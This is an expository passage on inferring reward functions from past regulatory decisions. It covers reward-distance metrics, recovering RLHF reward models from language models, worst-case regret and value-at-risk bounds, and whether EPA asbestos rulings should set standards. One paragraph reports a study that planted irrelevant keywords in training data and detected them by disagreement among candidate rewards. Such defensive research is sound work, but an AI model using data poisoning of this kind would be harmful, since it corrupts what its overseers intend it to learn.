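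$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which runs from 0 for functions that agree completely to 1 for exact opposites.

EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it can't recognise that two functions are equivalent when they differ only in how they spread an action's reward over its possible results. The permit function differs from the water function partly in this way, because it bases its penalty on the expected change in the lake rather than the actual change. If EPIC samples all states and actions with equal probability, it puts the two functions 0.95 apart, as if they were nearly opposites.

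STARC metrics, which Skalse and colleagues propose, remove both kinds of difference. One version picks any fixed policy $\pi$, such as "always leave the permit alone", and replaces each reward with

$$c(R)(s,a) = R(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

This is what the regulator would gain or lose by taking action $a$ once instead of following $\pi$. The next step divides each adjusted function by its length, which removes differences of scale. The last step measures the gap between them, and the version in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* halves the result so that it lies between 0 and 1:

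$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert.$$

The water function assigns a gain of $0.43 million to tightening beside a clear lake and a loss of $2 million to tightening beside a murky one. The permit function assigns the same values, so the distance between them is zero. The cheap-lake function assigns a loss of $1.39 million to tightening beside a clear lake.

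| Distance from the water function | Permit function (same decisions) | Cheap-lake function (different decision) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual measure, $ million | 12.3 | 4.2 |
| EPIC | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| STARC | 0 | 0.40 |

The figure of 0.40 would change somewhat with another choice of $\pi$, but the zero would not. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance also limits how much a system could lose. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total that a policy earns under the true function and $J_2(\pi)$ the total under the inferred one. If the inferred function ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

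$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \leq U \cdot \Big(\max_{\pi} J_1(\pi) - \min_{\pi} J_1(\pi)\Big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $U$ is a constant that depends on the environment. They also prove a lower bound, so a large distance means that some choice between policies would cost a lot. EPIC provides neither guarantee.

These guarantees hold only for the transition probabilities used in the calculation. For the two functions in the earlier plant example, the STARC distance is 0 at the old accident probability of 0.1 but rises to 1, the largest possible value, at 0.3. Someone who plans to use a function under new conditions should therefore calculate the distance under those conditions.

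A real record provides no true function to measure an estimate against, but the analyst can compare estimates from two halves of the record or from two choice models. If the estimates differ widely, at least one is wrong, but they may also agree because both share the same mistake. For a single trade-off, such as dollars per cancer case, the analyst only needs to compare the two implied values.

### Optimising the function and asking experts

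A function can pass every test so far and still assign absurd scores to options that no agency has considered. The direct check is to search for the actions it scores highest and show them to experts.

Even the options in the air pollution record can reveal a bad function. A system that used the first model's value of $153 million per case and picked the best-scoring option for every source would impose controls on six sources that the EPA left alone. One is pharmaceutical manufacturing, where controls would cost only $130,000 a year but the most exposed person's lifetime risk was 1 in a million. An expert would probably object that nobody there was in much danger, and that objection would point to the rule that the first model lacks.

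A tougher version of the test lets the system design new options, such as unusual substitutes or combinations of controls. If the experts see these mixed in with real past decisions, without knowing which are which, they can't simply defer to the agency or distrust the machine. They should also explain their objections, because their reasons often reveal a feature missing from the inferred function.

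Skalse and colleagues point out that this kind of test is resource-intensive and that a poor result may come from either a bad function or a system that optimised it badly. A misleadingly good result is more dangerous, since a weak search may miss a terrible action that a stronger system would find later. The experts also have to see the relevant effects, because they won't object to a chemical killing fish if its description doesn't mention them.

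Experts could also read the function itself if it were in a form they understood. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write candidate reward functions as code, and keep improving those that best explain an expert's behaviour. They report accurate rewards and strong policies on simulated robots, simple navigation tasks and phone apps. Someone with a little programming experience could notice that such a function leaves out fish, an omission that is much harder to spot in a neural network.

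### Language models with known rewards

Language models offer an unusual chance to run most of these tests on a real system. Developers often train them with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They build a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it without moving too far from its original behaviour. A researcher who knows the reward model can try to recover it from the language model's answers and compare the result with the original.

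In the ideal case, the trained model $\pi_E$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi_E(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds it to its original behaviour, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the maximum-entropy model with a different starting point. The change in how often the model gives an answer shows that answer's reward, up to one unknown constant for each prompt.

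Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this with two small models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used an automatic toxicity detector as the reward, then applied a maximum-margin method to text from before and after training. The recovered functions sorted toxic from harmless sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. But according to the paper's error analysis, the smaller model's function correctly classified only half of the toxic sentences and 99% of the harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, those rates would give an accuracy of about 75% rather than the reported 84%.

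The recovered functions were better at classifying sentences as toxic or harmless than at ranking them. In a simpler experiment with toxic and harmless adjectives, the rank correlation with the true reward (Kendall's tau) was only 0.40. Ignoring ties, this means about 70% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Joselowitz and colleagues also found eight functions that classified sentences about equally well but gave them very different scores. Some penalized toxic text heavily, while others mainly rewarded harmless text.

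They then retrained the original models on the recovered functions. For the smaller model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, slightly lower than the 6.7% achieved with the true reward. The larger model is a weaker test because the true reward had lowered its toxic share only from 23.7% to 22.2%. The recovered function lowered it to 22.3%. The method failed when the original training had gone badly, because it can find only the goals that show in the model's behaviour. In that case, the smaller model's recovered function did no better than guessing, and retraining on it raised the toxic share to 16.5%.

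In *The Alignment Auditor*, a later paper by members of the same group, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used Bayesian IRL to estimate a range of plausible rewards, adding the data in five rounds. They trained a language model on the average reward after each round. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing text with almost no meaning, such as "Edit. And". With the later rewards, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward.

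An accuracy test would have given little warning. In a separate comparison on the same language model, Bou and colleagues found that a single-round fit picked the less toxic text in 76.0% of pairs, and a five-round fit in 75.2%. This is good evidence for testing by optimisation but weaker evidence for working in rounds, since exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive together or in batches. When the researchers planted irrelevant keywords, disagreement among the plausible rewards also picked out the affected texts fairly reliably, while the toxicity detector did little better than chance.

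Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt so far in *IR³*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on each of five known reward models. They then taught a separate network to pick the trained model's answer to each prompt from a set that also held four answers from the untrained model. The network's scores had Spearman rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true rewards. The paper's introduction gives the figure as at least 0.89 throughout, which its results contradict. The scores and the true rewards also matched on about 90% of the answers in the top tenth, the range where a system optimising the reward will end up.

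Beigi and colleagues retrained the original model on each recovered reward and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the first trained model. The retrained models won between 45.8% and 49.2% of the comparisons, close to the 50% expected if the answers were indistinguishable. But a model trained with a standard method, which uses the same pairs of answers directly and fits no separate reward, won 49.6%. Matching the first trained model's behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the recovered reward is right. Beigi and colleagues say that they don't need the exact reward, only one that explains how training changed the model.

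A regulator's archive is much harder to work with than a language model. Researchers can ask a language model for as many answers as they like, see how it behaved before training, and rely on its training roughly following the formula above. Beigi and colleagues' rank correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.79 when they used 5,000 pairs of answers instead of 50,000, and the EPA's whole pesticide record has only 245 decisions.

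## Deciding with a set of candidate functions

A regulator's archive is usually too small, and its cases too alike, to identify a single function. Several candidates may pass every test and still give different results for a new case. Lazzati and Metelli observe that most methods then select one candidate arbitrarily and treat it as correct, without estimating how bad the resulting decisions could be if it is wrong. An analyst can instead keep and report the whole set, and look for an action that does acceptably well whichever candidate is right.

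### Building the set from limited data

The feasible set contains every function that would still fit the decisions if the record were unlimited. With a limited record, the analyst must also allow for errors in the estimates. At a discount factor of 0.9, the lake agency's decision to spend $9 million on a tighter permit implied at least $4 million of harm per murky year, if the permit lowered the chance of murkiness by 25 percentage points. But the analyst has to estimate that reduction from what happened at other lakes. If the analyst can only narrow it to between 20 and 30 points, harms above $5 million a year fit the decision, harms below $3.3 million don't, and those in between can't yet be classified.

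*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) turns this reasoning into a general method for experts who never err. The method builds a *confidence region* from two sets. The inner set contains only functions that fit under every plausible version of the transition probabilities, and the outer set contains every function that fits under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them with a probability that the analyst chooses, such as 95%. The method can also classify a function from another source as fitting, not fitting or undecided.

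The undecided region shrinks slowly. To know the permit's effect to within 5 points, the analyst needs about 400 years of observations under each permit, spread over many lakes. To know it to within 2.5 points takes four times as many. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that on the hardest problems any method needs a number of observations of at least the order of

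$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\Big),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a sequence, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $\varepsilon$ the permitted error and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and doubling the length of the sequences takes eight times as much. Even this assumes that the analyst can try any action in any state, which nobody can do with an archive.

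An archive that contains only the expert's own decisions is much less informative. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, if the analyst knows nothing about what the rejected actions would have led to, the only functions certain to fit are those that give the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other. In the earlier example, a regulator left a suspect drug on sale while a study ran. That decision fits any expected harm up to 5.5 times the drug's yearly benefit, because the study might clear the drug. An analyst who didn't know what would have followed a withdrawal could be sure only that harms up to the yearly benefit fit, which is the same limit that would apply if the regulator had ignored the future. Records from places that withdrew similar drugs would help show what follows a withdrawal.

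A *Bayesian posterior* gives each candidate a probability, and the analyst can report the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. For the suspect drug, the earlier calculation gave probabilities of 50%, 41% and 9% to harms of one, four and seven times the yearly benefit, so a 95% set must include all three. These probabilities are right only if the choice model and the *prior* (the probabilities the analyst started with) are both right. More decisions concentrate the posterior on functions that fit, but they can't change the relative probabilities of functions that predict the same decisions. In the plant example, accident values of −10 and −100 fit the old approvals equally well, so an analyst who starts out thinking −10 three times as likely as −100 will still think so however many such approvals are added.

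*Econometric bounds* rest on weaker assumptions but give a wider range. For asbestos, an analyst might assume only that the EPA's bans were worth their cost taken together, without specifying the size or distribution of the agency's errors. That gives only the lower bound of $2.6 million per case mentioned earlier, far below the $36.7 million at the bottom of the probit model's interval. Rambachan's method for judges also gives bounds, such as 3% to 20% for the share of detained older defendants who would have missed court. Data on more defendants would reduce the sampling error at each end of that range but would not close the gap between them, which comes from unobserved outcomes.

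| Construction | What it guarantees | Effect of more data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence region | The true feasible set lies between an inner and an outer set, with a chosen probability | The undecided region shrinks, but the feasible set stays as large as it is |
| Bayesian posterior | Correct probabilities, if the prior and the choice model are correct | Unlikely functions drop out, but functions that predict the same decisions keep their relative probabilities |
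| Econometric bounds | A range that contains the true value under weak assumptions, allowing for sampling error | The ends become more precise but stay apart |

### Minimising the largest possible loss

Lazzati and Metelli's rule, as mentioned earlier, is to pick the choice $x$ whose largest loss over the set $\mathcal{R}$ is smallest. The choice can be a ban, a policy or a forecast. If $L(R,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ when $R$ is the true function, the loss that remains is

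$$I = \min_{x}\ \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}}\ L(R,x).$$

They call $I$ the *uninformativeness* of the record for that use. When $x$ is an action and the loss is how far $x$ falls short of the best available action, the largest loss is the action's *worst-case regret*.

For example, any cut-off per cancer case from $39.5 million to $61.8 million or from $77.0 million to $115.1 million misclassifies at most four of the 31 asbestos rulings. Suppose an analyst treats every value in those two ranges as a candidate, and three new uses of asbestos come up for review. Banning each use would prevent one cancer case.

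| Cost of the ban | Candidates that favour a ban | Worst-case regret of a ban | Worst-case regret of permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | All | 0 | $95.1 million |
| $70 million | Upper range only | $30.5 million | $45.1 million |
| $150 million | None | $110.5 million | 0 |

Banning the $70 million use would waste $30.5 million if the EPA's true value were $39.5 million. Permitting it would give up a gain of $45.1 million if the true value were $115.1 million. The rule therefore requires a ban, as it would for any use that costs less than $77.3 million per case, halfway between the lowest and highest candidates. The record is fully informative for the $20 million and $150 million uses, where $I$ is zero, but leaves a possible loss of $30.5 million for the disputed $70 million use.

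Officials may be able to reduce that loss with a partial ban. If they banned 60% of the $70 million use, and the costs and cancers fell in proportion, the worst-case regret would be about $18 million.

A report would be more useful if it gave both ranges, the assumption that produced them, and the largest possible loss from each choice in each planned use. Reporting only "$49 million per case" hides the dispute. The analyst should also explain that the ranges come from counting errors, so they have no stated probability of containing the true value.

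The worst-case rule depends only on the ends of the set, so a candidate that barely fits has as much influence as one that fits well. Here, the chance that the EPA's value exceeds $70 million is well under 1% if the original probit model is right, but about 58% under the logit version, where errors grow with the stakes. If the analyst starts by giving the two models equal weight and then accounts for the record being 13 times as probable under the probit, the chance is roughly 4% and the average value is about $51 million. Minimising the expected loss would therefore mean permitting the $70 million use. Lazzati and Metelli choose the worst-case rule because their setting provides no probabilities, but an analyst who has defensible ones should be reluctant to discard them.

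The best compromise between candidate reward functions may not be any of the candidates. Suppose one candidate scores withdrawing a drug at 10, restricting it to hospitals at 5 and leaving it on sale at 0, and the only other candidate swaps the scores for withdrawal and sale. Withdrawing the drug or leaving it on sale could score 10 less than the best option, but restricting it would score only 5 less under either candidate. Neither candidate ranks restriction highest, so a system that needs a single reward function would do best with one from outside the set. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can happen and say that, as far as they know, nobody had looked for a reward function outside the set before.

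Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another by the expert's values, using records of nearly optimal behaviour and the expert's comparisons between pairs of episodes or policies. It finds the smallest difference $m$ and the largest difference $M$ that any candidate gives, then reports the midpoint, $(M+m)/2$, with a possible error of $(M-m)/2$. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the error is at most $I + \varepsilon$, and that the data needed grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The proof requires some reward function to satisfy all the constraints with some margin. More data reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $I$, which can be reduced only by new kinds of evidence.

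In their one small experiment, a simulated person, Alice, valued three kinds of object on a three-lane road by amounts the algorithm didn't know. The algorithm had to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left. One set of demonstrations and five comparisons were consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm chose the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by up to 0.82. The true figure was 0.39. An arbitrarily chosen candidate could have been wrong by up to 1.64. But the range includes both negative and positive numbers, so the evidence didn't show which policy Alice preferred. The experiment also used exact policies and transition probabilities, so it didn't test how well the algorithm works with limited data.

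### Referring a case to people

A system could refer the disputed asbestos use to officials instead of accepting a possible loss of $30.5 million. This is worthwhile if the officials know their own priorities and their time costs less than the loss they might prevent. A panel would cost less than $30.5 million. But if the use were a thousand times smaller, so that a ban cost $70,000 and prevented a thousandth of a case, the worst-case regret would be $30,500, so a $50,000 panel would not be worth convening.

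The officials' answer also helps with later cases. If they decide carefully enough to avoid mistakes, permitting the $70 million use rules out the upper range, and banning it rules out the lower one. If they permit it, the remaining candidates run from $39.5 million to $61.8 million, and the rule's worst-case regret on any later use that would cause one cancer is at most about $11 million, compared with a possible $38 million before the referral. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies a similar idea to robots, which ask the questions that should most reduce a high-end estimate of the learned policy's loss.

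Referral has drawbacks that this calculation omits. Delay may itself be harmful, and officials who receive hundreds of cases may start approving the system's suggestions without reading them. It also makes sense to send officials a few randomly chosen cases on which the candidates agree, because if every candidate leaves out the same effect, such as fish deaths, they will agree and still be wrong.

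### Using probabilities to bound the loss

An analyst who trusts the choice model can use the posterior to set aside very unlikely candidates. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw many reward functions from the posterior and calculate how much a policy would lose under each. The 95th percentile of these losses is the policy's *value at risk*, a term from finance. The policy loses no more than this amount under 95% of the posterior.

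A limited number of draws gives only an estimate of that percentile, so they use a slightly higher loss as the bound. With $N$ draws and a quantile $\alpha$, it is number

$$k = \Big\lceil N\alpha + z\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \Big\rceil$$

in the sorted list, where $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 1,000 draws, the analyst would take the 961st loss instead of the 950th.

The method was tested on 200 random grids where a simulated traveller's preferences among types of terrain were unknown. With a single demonstration, its upper bound on the loss averaged 0.94 and was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of trials. An older bound, which doesn't use a model of how the demonstrator chooses, was 143 with one demonstration and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

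An unrestricted worst case can rank policies wrongly, as Brown and Niekum showed in a driving simulation. They gave the learner one demonstration of safe driving in which the driver changed lanes at random, then calculated the worst case over all possible weights, including those that the demonstration made very unlikely. This measure ranked a policy that drove safely but preferred the right-hand lane below one that deliberately hit other cars. The worst-case function penalised the safe policy for using the lanes differently from the demonstrator. The value-at-risk bound ranked the policies correctly. Lazzati and Metelli's rule is less prone to this problem because it considers only functions that fit the record.

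The reliability of the probabilistic bound depends on how accurate the choice model is. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time and the model assumed nearly perfect choices, the bound was often lower than the true loss. An analyst who overestimates how consistent an agency was will therefore be too confident that a policy is safe.

Value at risk also doesn't measure how bad the remaining 5% of cases are. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) uses *conditional value at risk*, the average over the worst cases, and lets the user weigh it against the average over all cases. Suppose the same choice arises for another drug. Keeping it on sale is worth 4.5, 1.5 or −1.5 times its yearly benefit, with probabilities of 50%, 41% and 9%, and withdrawing it is worth nothing. On average, keeping it is worth 2.7 times the yearly benefit, but the average over the worst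 tenth of cases is −1.2 times. A user who puts at least 31% of the weight on the overall average would keep the drug on sale, while a more cautious user would withdraw it. In the paper's tests, this kind of balance worked better overall than considering only the worst case or only the average.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) later applied the same tools to larger problems. It can measure loss relative to the demonstrator, and the resulting policies tend to copy the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and try to do better where the posterior leaves little doubt about the reward. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the tools to data collection, using value-at-risk bounds to judge whether a learner has seen enough demonstrations to stop.

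### Caution outside the original conditions

A system that learns from agencies' past decisions may face conditions different from those in which the decisions were made. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is an early account of how a system should handle this. It covers hand-written reward functions, but the argument also applies to inferred ones. A designer tries out a reward function in a training environment and keeps it if the system behaves well there. The function is therefore evidence of what the designer wants in that environment, but much weaker evidence of what they want elsewhere.

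In their model, a designer whose true weights are $w^*$ writes down weights $\tilde{w}$ with probability

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^* \cdot \phi(\xi) \mid \tilde{w}\big]\Big).$$

The expectation is the true value of the behaviour $\xi$ that $\tilde{w}$ produces in the training environment, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at this task. If that environment contains no lava, the expectation is the same whether the designer hates lava or doesn't mind it, so the written function gives no evidence about the designer's view of lava, even if it assigns lava a weight of zero.

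Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot. The designer's training map had only dirt, grass and a target, while the new maps were 5% lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava. A robot that treated the value of lava as unknown and planned cautiously mostly avoided it. In another test, two sensors had always agreed during training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised. By the same logic, if an agency's bans had always prevented cancer and lung scarring together, a cautious system would look for options that reduce both. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier's labels for the terrain. The literal robot failed because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder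 because it had to find a reward, based on the raw sensor readings, that explained behaviour planned from the labels, and also estimate how uncertain that reward was.

The same caution would keep the robot away from a pot of gold it had never seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect that systems will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. They also warn that the method can't work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

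### When the set is too wide or too narrow

Choosing by the worst case can prevent action even when conditions are close to familiar ones. In the plant example, the agency's approvals establish only that $0.9g + 0.1h = 0.8$, where $g$ is the value of a good result and $h$ the value of an accident. Suppose a new design has an 11% chance of an accident instead of 10%. Approving it is then worth about $0.79 + 0.011h$. If the analyst allows values of $h$ from −100 to 0, approval could lose 0.32 and refusal could lose 0.79, so the rule approves the plant. If the analyst allows values down to −1,000, approval could lose more than 10, so the rule refuses a plant almost identical to those the agency usually approved. The analyst can't tell from the old approvals which limit is right. Without any limit on $h$ in either direction, approval and refusal could both lose any amount, so the rule can't choose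 between them.

A set can also be too narrow, in which case it may exclude the true function and the guarantees may not hold. Every candidate in the asbestos example favours permitting the $150 million use. But if the EPA's true value were $200 million, the top of the interval from the logit version, permitting it would lose $50 million. The system would also have had no reason to refer the case to officials.

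To allow for errors in the choice model, the analyst can add functions that fit the record less well. One version in Lazzati and Metelli's framework assumes that the expert's policy may fall short of the best one by up to $t$:

$$\mathcal{R}_t = \Big\{R : V_R^{\pi_E}(s_0) \geq \max_{\pi} V_R^{\pi}(s_0) - t\Big\}.$$

If the lake agency's $9 million decision could have been a mistake costing up to $2 million, the minimum harm of a murky year falls from $4 million to $3.1 million. If the mistake could have cost $9 million, the minimum falls to zero, and the decision is no longer evidence that the agency minded murky water.

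A wider set of candidates puts more cases in dispute and increases the possible losses. If the asbestos analyst accepts cut-offs with five errors instead of four, the candidates include every value from $20.1 million to at least $120 million. A use that costs $30 million per case, which every candidate would previously have banned, is now in dispute. For the $70 million use, the smallest worst-case regret rises from $30.5 million to $49.9 million. The analyst could instead combine the 95% intervals from the probit and logit models, which together cover about $30 million to $200 million. That would put the $150 million use in dispute as well.

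For sequences of decisions, a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. A set of candidate functions widened to allow for such errors may therefore be unbounded unless the analyst also limits how large the rewards can be. The analyst has to get that limit from outside the record, and the worst-case choice may depend on it, as it did for the plant.

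An analyst who widens the set of candidate functions also has to include the right kind of function. In the air pollution record, accepting a wider range of dollar values per case would make the candidates disagree about more sources, but none of them would represent the EPA's apparent rule for high individual risks. To represent that rule, the analyst would have to add functions with a limit on individual risk.

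## Whether past decisions should set the standard

Even if the analyst overcomes these difficulties and establishes that the EPA valued preventing a cancer case at $49 million in 1989, a regulator today, or an AI system working for one, would still have to decide whether to use the same figure. More evidence about the officials of 1989 can't settle this, because it would only show what they did, not what anyone ought to do now. Engineers and psychologists have argued about the question since the late 1960s, when it came up over the safety of nuclear power.

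### Risks that people already live with

Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the classic case for relying on past decisions in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He argued that society has found acceptable balances between technology's benefits and harms by trial, error and correction. When a technology causes too many deaths for the good it does, people avoid it or demand that it be made safer. After a few decades, the remaining death rate is roughly the one they are prepared to tolerate. That rate reflects the direct experience of millions of people, more than any panel of experts has. Starr estimated that conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and used that figure as a yardstick for nuclear plants.

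He drew three quantitative conclusions, which Otway and Cohen (1975) quoted and then checked in *Revealed Preferences*. The public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. The risk of dying from disease seems to serve as a psychological yardstick for other risks. Acceptable risk rises with about the third power of the benefit, so people will accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

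Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's data and got different powers from his. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8 power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make only about 3.5 times the risk acceptable. For involuntary activities, risk rose with roughly the sixth power, so doubling the benefit would make about 64 times the risk acceptable, but that curve rested on only three points. The two curves also cross, so no single ratio such as 1,000 separates them. Starr had found the third-power pattern in miners' wages too, but the pattern disappeared when Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour as pay for the work itself, leaving only the part of the wage that might compensate for danger.

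The benefit estimates were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, based on how far national income might fall without it, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 from the industry's output. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold change in the benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as Starr's gap between voluntary and involuntary risks. Starr had attached warnings to his results, but people who cited him often left the warnings out.

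Even a perfect curve would show only what risks people had put up with. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein point out in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that Starr's method assumes society has already reached an "essentially optimum" balance. People may live with a risk because they don't know about it or can't afford to avoid it. A car buyer can't choose a safety feature that no manufacturer sells. If we treat the resulting death rate as a standard, we carry those limits into future decisions.

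In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested the assumption by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The members thought most of the current risks were too high. Their ratings of existing risks bore little relation to their ratings of the benefits, but the risks they would accept rose with the benefits. This suggests that Starr was right that people accept more danger in return for more benefit, but wrong that existing accident rates show how much danger they will accept. The evidence is thin, because the respondents all came from one organisation and didn't have to give anything up for the extra safety they asked for.

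### Consistency and precedent

A better argument for following past decisions is consistency, which doesn't require those decisions to have been ideal. In 1989 the EPA banned asbestos-cement shingles at a cost of $77 million per cancer case avoided, but left asbestos-reinforced plastics on sale when banning them would have cost $62 million per case, so a shingle manufacturer could fairly complain. A fixed value per case avoided, even a debatable one, would hold both products to the same standard and let companies work out in advance which products were likely to stay on the market.

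Past rulings also have some democratic authority. Regulators act under laws that elected legislators wrote, publish their reasons, and answer to courts. An AI developer who decided how much money preventing a case of cancer is worth would have done none of this. *Philosophical Origins of the Economic Valuation of Life* describes a related liberal tradition, which holds that the state should respect its citizens' values and decisions even if other choices would make them healthier or richer. Economists developed ways to measure revealed preferences partly so that public policy could be based on those values and decisions. But the tradition concerns people's choices about their own lives. An agency chooses for other people, so its decisions deserve the same respect only to the extent that it represents them.

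An institution can defer to its past decisions without assuming they were all correct, as courts do. In the US Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, a panel of judges must follow an earlier panel's reading of a law even if it believes that reading is wrong, as National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026) explains. People can then rely on a ruling without guessing which judges will hear the next case.

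Some researchers want the law to guide AI systems. In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI", agents that refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. In 2026 Noam Kolt and colleagues set out a broader programme of "legal alignment", in which AI systems would also borrow the methods lawyers use to interpret rules and apply them to new cases. Both proposals rely on the authority of public institutions, but neither requires anyone to infer weights from rulings. A precedent comes with reasons, so a later court can decide that those reasons don't apply to a new case, and a higher court can overrule the precedent. Someone who has only an implied value of $49 million, with no reasons attached, can't tell whether it should also apply to a chemical that mainly harms children.

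### If the past decisions were wrong

Critics can object that inferred weights are either unnecessary or wrong as a guide to new decisions. If the agency's past decisions were right, it can carry on as before, but if they were wrong, the weights that explain them are wrong too.

The dilemma leaves out decisions that are right on average but inconsistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to the judgements of each of 29 clinical psychologists, who had used personality tests to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The formulas were usually more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, because they applied each psychologist's own weights consistently. An agency could gain from the same consistency. If $49 million were the right value, a regulator who applied it every time would not have banned the shingles.

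However, averaging doesn't remove an error shared by all the decisions. At $5 million per life, the value suggested by wages in dangerous jobs, 12 of the 21 asbestos bans with cost estimates are still worthwhile. Together they would have cost $42 million and prevented 185 cancer cases. The other nine would have cost $488 million and prevented 16 cases. Whether those nine were worthwhile depends on whether $5 million or $49 million is closer to the true value, and we couldn't settle that by collecting a thousand more rulings from the same officials. We would need an independent reason to prefer one figure, and that reason, rather than the past decisions, would then set the standard.

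The value also depends on which agency's decisions the analyst uses. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected cost estimates for more than 500 life-saving measures in the United States. The median cost of saving a year of life was about $19,000 for medical measures and $2.8 million for the control of toxic substances. A system that learned from one field's decisions would adopt that field's spending per year of life saved, and one that learned from all of them would adopt an average that nobody had chosen. Moving money from the expensive measures to the cheap ones could save more lives for the same budget. Some of the variation may reflect real preferences, though, since people are no more consistent about risks to themselves. For example, a person who won't wear a seat belt may still pay a great deal for a doubtful cancer treatment.

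Past decisions can be unjust as well as inefficient. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program ranked them lower. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted spending well, but an analyst who inferred values from that spending would have concluded that a Black patient's health was worth less than a white patient's.

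In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that preferences are a poor target for AI systems, whether inferred from choices or asked for directly. People's values often can't be reduced to one scale, and a preference doesn't show whether the reason behind it was good. They would instead align a system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected should agree on. For a regulator, such a standard would forbid favours for a political ally. But a function fitted to the regulator's rulings would treat those favours as part of what the regulator valued, unless the analyst knew about them and removed them.

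Past decisions are still relevant. People trying to agree on standards for a regulator will want to know how regulators have behaved, and they may find that experienced officials noticed considerations that nobody had written down. But the decisions would be evidence for the discussion, and the participants could reject them.

### What became of the asbestos ban

Most of the asbestos bans behind the $49 million estimate never took lasting effect, because the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the 1989 rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). According to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025), the main legal ground was that the EPA hadn't shown it had chosen the "least burdensome" way of controlling the risk, as the Toxic Substances Control Act then required. The court also objected to how the EPA had treated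 delayed cancers and substitutes and, as Van Houtven and Cropper note, thought the costs were too high for the benefits.

The judges reached that last conclusion much as an auditor would, by comparing cost with lives saved. They calculated that the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over 13 years, or $30 million to $40 million per life. They remarked that swallowed toothpicks would probably kill more than a dozen people in the same period, and they did not believe that Congress would have considered that cost per life reasonable.

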